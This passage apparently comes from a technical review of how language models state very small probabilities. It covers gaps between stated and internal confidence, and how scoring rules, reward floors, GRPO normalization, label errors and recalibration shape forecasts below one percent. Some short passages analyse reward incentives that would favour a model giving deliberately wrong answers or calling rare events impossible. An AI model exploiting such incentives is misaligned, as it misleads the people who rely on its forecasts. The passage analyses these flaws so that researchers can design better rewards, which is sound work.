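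Miao and Ungar favour the misreport reading, and results from several other models support it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 55%, compared with 70% for a measure based on its token probabilities and 81% for a probe. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a calculation was using corrupted input, but describes stated confidence in the models it studied as a yes-or-no check on whether an output looks plausible. Such a check could not distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

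In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a specialized forecasting model, would prove correct. The probes' expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were correct only 70% of the time.

But the probe and the stated probabilities were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 76%. The probe's advantage was having learned from thousands of outcomes how often answers of each kind prove correct. Adjusting the stated numbers with the same outcomes might have removed most of the difference. Stated probabilities below 50% were already nearly calibrated. The lowest group in the results ran from 0% to 10%, so the results don't show whether stated probabilities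 below one percent are also nearly calibrated.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) supports the view that token probabilities and stated confidence measure different things. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

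Stated confidence could predict whether a model answers or withholds even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness, provided that the model withheld any answer rated below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted correctness. If the same applies to rare events, a stated 1% may partly reflect whether the model would give "it won't happen" as its answer, which could be the same whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.001%.

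The wording of a question can affect the probability a model gives, even when the right answer doesn't change. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a biased coin. They compared the token probability of heads on the next toss with the model's estimate of how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads. For most models, they calculated this estimate by averaging the numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by their token probabilities. An ideal observer with the same evidence would give the same probability both ways.

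Llama-3.1-8B's next-outcome probability rose by 0.74 points for each extra percentage point of heads in a record of 64 tosses, but by only 0.01 points for each extra point in a reported rate. The stated estimates of the three smallest models showed the opposite pattern. They followed a reported rate fairly closely but rose by only 0.02 to 0.32 points for each extra point of heads in a record. Asking for the probability of the next toss, instead of the number of heads in 100, raised that response to between 0.43 and 0.66, so part of the gap came from what the question asked for.

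The rest doesn't look like a misreport either. When Qwen3-8B first counted the heads in writing, its estimate followed the record almost perfectly, at 0.96. This suggests that without the written count, the model had not worked out the estimate it needed, although the prompt contained all the evidence. Some larger models did well without counting in writing. These tests used rates from 5% to 95%, so expecting the same behaviour at 0.1% is an extrapolation.

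Each explanation fits only some of the gaps. When a tester treats the probability of "Yes", or of a word in a story, as the chance of an event, the better explanation is that the internal probability and the stated number are answers to different questions. Neither explanation covers failures to follow a requested rate, because the models state the rate correctly and then don't act on it. In such cases, the stated number is often the more accurate one. Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 real survey questions without giving it the distribution in the prompt. The model misplaced 22% of the probability when asked for the distribution of answers, compared with 46% when it answered as 100 separate people. Some misreporting of confidence in answers seems likely, at least in small models.

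Nobody seems to have collected the evidence needed to support the view that models misreport their own estimates for events below one percent. Suppose a model writes 1% for events with known probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%. If a probe could separate the two groups, even for kinds of event absent from the probe's training data, the model would have information that its answers leave out. Altering that signal should then also change decisions that depend on the risk, such as whether the model recommends paying $50 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000. If those decisions didn't change, the probe may have found something that the model doesn't use as an estimate. If no probe could separate the groups, the model would probably have no finer estimate to report. The view that the internal and stated numbers differ because they answer different questions would gain support if the gap closed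 once both prompts were about exactly the same quantity.

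## How training and scoring treat very small probabilities

If a model has no estimate finer than 1% for a rare event, one reason may be that its training never rewarded a finer one. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast. The model writes a probability for an event whose outcome the developers know, a formula calculates a reward from the probability and the outcome, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. What the model learns about probabilities below 1% depends on the formula and on the accuracy of the recorded outcomes.

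### The Brier and log scores

Most of these formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The two most common are the Brier score and the log score. Written as losses, so that lower is better, they are

Brier loss = (1 − r)² if the event happens, and r² if it doesn't,

log loss = −ln r if the event happens, and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't,

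where r is the stated probability. Even an honest forecast has some expected loss, so the useful quantity is how much an error adds to it. If the true probability is p, the error adds (r − p)² to the expected Brier loss. To the expected log loss it adds the KL divergence, the same measure that *ProbabilityBench* used.

| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
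| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.00000001 | Infinite |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

A model might state 0.01% for an event whose true probability is 1%, or 1% for an event whose true probability is 0.01%. The Brier score penalizes these errors equally on average because both are off by 0.99 percentage points. The log score penalizes the underestimate almost four times as much as the overestimate. A Brier reward gives a model little reason to fix either error, since the penalty for stating 40% for a fair coin toss is about 100 times as large.

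Log loss and the Brier score both penalize the same proportional error less as events get rarer. Overestimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 100 adds about 0.00009 to the expected log loss, a hundredth of what the same error adds for an event with a probability of 0.01%. The increase in the expected Brier score is 10,000 times smaller for the rarer event.

Expected losses are averages, so they also don't reflect how uneven the feedback is. If a training set contains 500 events with a true probability of 0.01%, there is a 95% chance that none of them happens. In that case, lowering the forecast reduces the loss on every event, and the model can't learn from the data whether to stop at 0.01% or continue to 0.0001%.

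Average scores have the same weakness when testers use them to compare forecasters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every common one has an average Brier loss of about 0.125. Another who answers 5% on every rare one, but has a loss of 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the common ones, gets a better average of about 0.10. With a base rate of 0.1%, perfect foresight would lower the loss by only 0.001 per question compared with always predicting the base rate.

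Rewarding calibration alone would be worse. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals elect a pope from among themselves. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95 is more useful but less well calibrated, because one of the five favourites wins and none of the others do. The more useful forecast scores better under both scoring rules, with a total log loss of 3.2, compared with 5.6 for the uniform forecast, and a total Brier loss of 0.85, compared with 0.99.

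A developer may still have good reason to choose the Brier score. When a model chooses an answer and rates its confidence, training often combines a reward for being right with a score for the rating. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that the log score can outweigh the reward for being right. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point and the model's log loss is subtracted. With honest ratings, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong and rates at 0% scores 0. If the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, it would do better to give a deliberately wrong one. With the Brier score, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of being right, so the more probable answer always has the higher expected reward. This problem doesn't arise in forecasting, where the model can't choose the outcome.

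### Two kinds of floor in the reward

The log loss is infinite when an event that was given a probability of zero happens, so developers usually set a minimum probability. The effect of this minimum depends on whether it applies to the whole forecast or only to the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Clipping raises any forecast below a set minimum to that minimum before scoring it, so all forecasts below the minimum earn the same reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) and *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) both clip at 0.001, or 0.1%. If an event has a 0.01% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.01% still gets the best expected score, but so does every other forecast from 0% to 0.1%.

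Other software applies the minimum only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that for a sufficiently rare event, this makes a forecast of zero better than the truth. The proof compares the two forecasts as follows:

1. Take an event whose true probability, δ, is below the 0.1% floor.
2. If the event happens, the honest forecast and the forecast of zero both count as 0.1%, so their losses are equal.
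3. If the event doesn't happen, the honest forecast gave that outcome a probability of 1 − δ and has a loss of −ln(1 − δ). The forecast of zero gave it 100% and has no loss.
4. Zero is therefore never worse and usually better. Its average advantage is −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which is approximately δ.

The argument also works for an event whose true probability is exactly at the floor. For slightly more common events, zero still has the best expected score up to a true probability of about 0.27%.

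The table gives the total expected loss for 10,000 events, each with a true probability of 0.01%:

| Stated probability | Brier loss | Log loss, no minimum | Log loss, forecast clipped at 0.1% | Log loss, floor only on the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | Infinite | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.0080 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 1% | 1.9800 | 105.1 | 105.1 | 105.1 |

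Neither clipping nor a floor on the probability given to the actual outcome explains why a model would never go below 1%, because both still heavily penalize it for stopping there. Clipping scores every number up to 0.1% the same, so a habit such as rounding may determine which one the model writes. The floor on the actual outcome rewards the model for calling a rare event impossible.

The flaw doesn't affect Ye and colleagues' main results. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. Their main reward was the Brier score, which needs no minimum probability, and they used the log score only in a side experiment.

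Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that clipping has little effect if the minimum is small enough. That is reasonable for their task, in which Meta's Llama 3 8B rated its confidence in trivia answers from 0 to 10. The rating scale matters more than clipping there, because the lowest rating above 0 stands for 10%. Under their reward, 0 is the rating with the best expected score whenever an answer has less than about a 2.2% chance of being right. A model trained on this reward should therefore rate everything below one percent at 0, which the researchers define as certainty that the answer is wrong.

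### When training rescales the reward

A good scoring rule can still produce bad forecasts if the training method rescales the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

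In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories with known probabilities. Their toy model could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With standard GRPO, it learned to answer 1% for every category with a true probability below 50%, and 99% for every category above 50%. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of answers. They found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, where the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

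The division is especially harmful for rare events. Suppose half the answers in a group are 0.1% and half are 1%. The log score favours the higher answer by 2.3 points if the event happens, and the lower answer by only 0.009 points if it doesn't. The first difference is about 250 times larger, which compensates for how seldom the event happens. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal, so the more frequent outcome dominates.

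Ye and colleagues extend this analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. With large groups, the probability that training rewards for outcome k is proportional to

(true probability of k) / (standard deviation of the rewards when k happens + a small constant).

In the example, ignoring the constant, an event with a true probability of 1% gets a target of about 0.004%. The target changes as the model's answers change, so training may not end there. But the example shows that very low forecasts may come from the training method instead of from evidence. Bereket and Leskovec's models could not give forecasts below 1%, so we can't tell how far their forecasts would otherwise have fallen.

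### Five scoring rules tested on one model

Turtel and colleagues left out the division when they compared five scoring rules as rewards for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They used the same data and settings for every rule. The questions, 7,076 for training and 965 for testing, came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The model saw only articles published before each forecast date and answered with a decimal between 0 and 1.

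The rules differ in how much weight they give to errors in different parts of the probability scale. For any of them, the extra loss from stating r when the truth is p is

∫ from p to r of (t − p) w(t) dt,

where w(t) is the weight at probability t. It is constant for the Brier score and proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score. The Beta scores have two settings, a and b, and a weight proportional to t^(a−1) × (1 − t)^(b−1). The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²).

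| Rule | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 1% | Weight at 12.5% | Weight at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 250 | 25 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.25 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 1 |
| Beta(8,8) | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.003 | 1 |

Turtel and colleagues included Beta(2,8) because it emphasizes lower probabilities. But its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches zero, so its weight at 0.1% is a quarter of its weight at 50%. Of the five rules, only the log score gives much extra weight to the range below one percent, and clipping removes its effect below 0.1%.

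The researchers sampled five forecasts for each test question. These are the results, with higher values better only in the last column:

| Reward | Log loss | Brier loss | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
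| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| No forecasting training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

All five rewards improved the model, but the differences between the log and Brier rewards were small. In repeat runs with three random seeds per reward, the log-trained models had a slightly lower average Brier loss than the Brier-trained models (0.1651 compared with 0.1662) and the same average AUROC. The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average, although their calibration errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.063.

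The trained models gave many more low forecasts than the original model. The simplest explanation is that they learned how often news questions resolve "no". Only 27.0% of training questions and 28.5% of test questions resolved "yes". Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier loss into reduced bias, better information and reduced noise. For every reward, the largest part was reduced bias, which concerns the average level of the forecasts. This is consistent with a general downward shift, but it doesn't show that the models learned to separate 1% from 0.1%.

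The test could not have shown that. Its calibration measure uses ten bins, and the lowest runs from 0% to 10%. There are 4,825 forecasts, five for each question, but only 965 outcomes. If 100 of the questions had a true probability of 0.1%, there would be a 90% chance that none of those events happened. By the rule of three, that result would show only that their average probability was below about 3%. Errors at very small probabilities would also have little effect on the log loss. If a tenth of the questions concerned events at 0.01% and a model stated 1% for all of them, correcting the error would lower its average log loss by about 0.001, whereas the three log-trained models differed from one another by up to 0.009.

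### Errors in recorded outcomes

A scoring rule compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 100,000 events each have a true probability of 0.1%, and the records are wrong for 1% of the events that happen and 1% of those that don't. About 100 events happen, and 99 of them are recorded as "yes". Of the 99,900 that don't happen, 999 are also recorded as "yes". The records therefore show 1,098 events, or about 1.1%, and only 9% of those happened.

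Paleka and colleagues give the general formula:

recorded frequency = e + (1 − 2e)p,

where e is the error rate and p is the true probability. The recorded frequency gets the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, so a model trained on these records should state 1.1% for an event at 0.1%. As the true probability approaches zero, the best answer approaches 1%. Errors in the records can therefore create a floor of 1% even if the reward has no minimum, and with this error rate, clipping at 0.1% would hardly matter. The log score also pushes harder towards the wrong answer. An honest forecast of 0.1% adds 0.016 to the log loss but only 0.0001 to the Brier loss.

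Paleka and colleagues also show that when some outcomes are recorded incorrectly, a forecaster can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and 1% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, a forecaster who knows every true probability can lower its log loss by never going below about 2% or above about 98%. The improvement is only about 0.0002 per question, because few events have probabilities that extreme.

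Error rates around 1% are realistic. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and later record the answers. An expert checked 100 of them and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have had no answer because the required data were unavailable. The researchers estimate an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

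For rare events, the most relevant error is a "no" that wrongly becomes a "yes". About 70% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved "no", so one such error in their sample suggests a rate of about 1.4%. With only one case, the real rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to nearly 8%.

The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant, but it varies with the question. Hardly anyone would wrongly record an earthquake of magnitude 9.3, but people can easily misjudge whether a government has "officially announced" a policy. A model might learn a floor for vaguely worded political questions but not for earthquakes. Turtel and colleagues excluded questions without a clear answer, which should reduce such errors, but they don't report an error rate.

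A developer who knew the error rate could reverse the formula, but would need to know the rate very precisely. If the real rate is 0.9% and the developer assumes 1%, an event with a true probability of 0.1% has a recorded frequency of 0.998%, and the corrected probability is slightly below zero. Checking more carefully is a better solution, but it is slow, and Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question.

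### Weighted scores and computable answers

One remedy is to give errors near zero more weight. With a weight proportional to 1/t², a hundredfold error would carry about the same penalty however rare the event. But if the model stated 0.01% and the outcome was wrongly recorded as "yes", the penalty would be almost 10,000 points, compared with 9.2 under the log score and 1 under the Brier score.

Giving extreme events more weight in training has had mixed results, even with reliable measurements. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* reports tests on three types of statistical model that forecast UK wind speeds. With ordinary training, none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, and making the models more flexible didn't help. Adding a weighted score to the training objective can improve forecasts of extremes, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because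 a model can also improve its score by making its forecasts more informative. Directly penalizing miscalibration at the extremes made those forecasts more reliable but worsened the forecasts of ordinary winds. The same trade-off seems likely in language models, but these results don't show how large it would be.

Questions with computable answers avoid errors in the records and the need to wait for rare events. If a program dealt 10,000 poker hands and rewarded a model according to the outcomes, only two or three hands would contain four of a kind. If the program instead compared the model's answer with the known probability of 0.024%, every question would provide useful feedback. The reward could also depend on the ratio between the answer and the known probability, as Parulekar and Liu's loss does. Their loss stays finite even when the answer is zero.

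Such questions would also fill a gap in existing training data. Bosse and colleagues planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98% as trivial, and kept them only because there were so few. In a simulation, Bereket and Leskovec showed that training on events with known probabilities can produce good calibration, although they rewarded the model based on outcomes and allowed no answer below 1%.

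The main uncertainty is whether the skill would carry over. A model trained on card games may learn to calculate odds without getting better at estimating the chance that a bank will fail. Bereket and Leskovec also note that training on known probabilities requires reliable values in advance. A mixture of calculated odds, simulations and well-measured base rates would probably teach more than card games alone, but checking this requires testing the model on kinds of rare events it hasn't seen in training.

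### Recalibration after the forecast

Developers can also correct a model's forecasts without retraining it. The usual method, Platt scaling, changes a stated probability r to

σ(a × ln(r/(1 − r)) + b),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and a and b are numbers that the developer chooses or fits to past outcomes. If a is greater than 1 and b is zero, the correction moves forecasts away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that this kind of correction gave the best Brier scores among the methods it compared.

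The right correction depends on the forecaster. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a test in which multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by √3 raised the average Brier loss from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This correction reduces probabilities near zero by a far larger factor than those in the middle of the scale, changing 30% to 19%, 10% to 2.2% and 1% to 0.035%. If a model correctly gave four of a kind a 0.024% chance, the correction would change it to about 1 in 1.9 million, roughly 450 times too low. An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the software would first need to clip it to a value above zero.

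Fitting a and b to outcomes is safer than fixing them, but it requires outcomes from the same kind of question. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), fitted Platt scaling reduced the Brier loss by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without task-specific training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained models. The scaling hardly changed how well the models ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones.

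A fitted correction can also nearly erase differences between small probabilities. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling and a similar method often reduced calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but tended to do so by moving every answer close to the base rate. For example, if the correction multiplied the log-odds by a slope *a* of 0.1, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% would afterward differ by a factor of at most 1.6, instead of 100.

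Platt scaling also has a more basic limit: it uses only the stated number. If a model gives 1% for both a 1% event and a 0.01% event, Platt scaling corrects both to the same value. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, avoid this by training a small language model that takes the question as well as the original forecast as input. They trained it on 7,824 questions with known outcomes and human forecasts. On 1,614 later questions, it was generally more accurate and better calibrated than Platt scaling and similar methods.

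This corrector could in principle recognize that one of the two events is much rarer, but its training data probably contain little information about how much rarer. The human forecasts from Metaculus came in 100 bins, so 0.9% and 0.01% would fall into the same one. The outcomes would help only if the training set contained enough rare events. Dai and colleagues report no separate results for forecasts below one percent.
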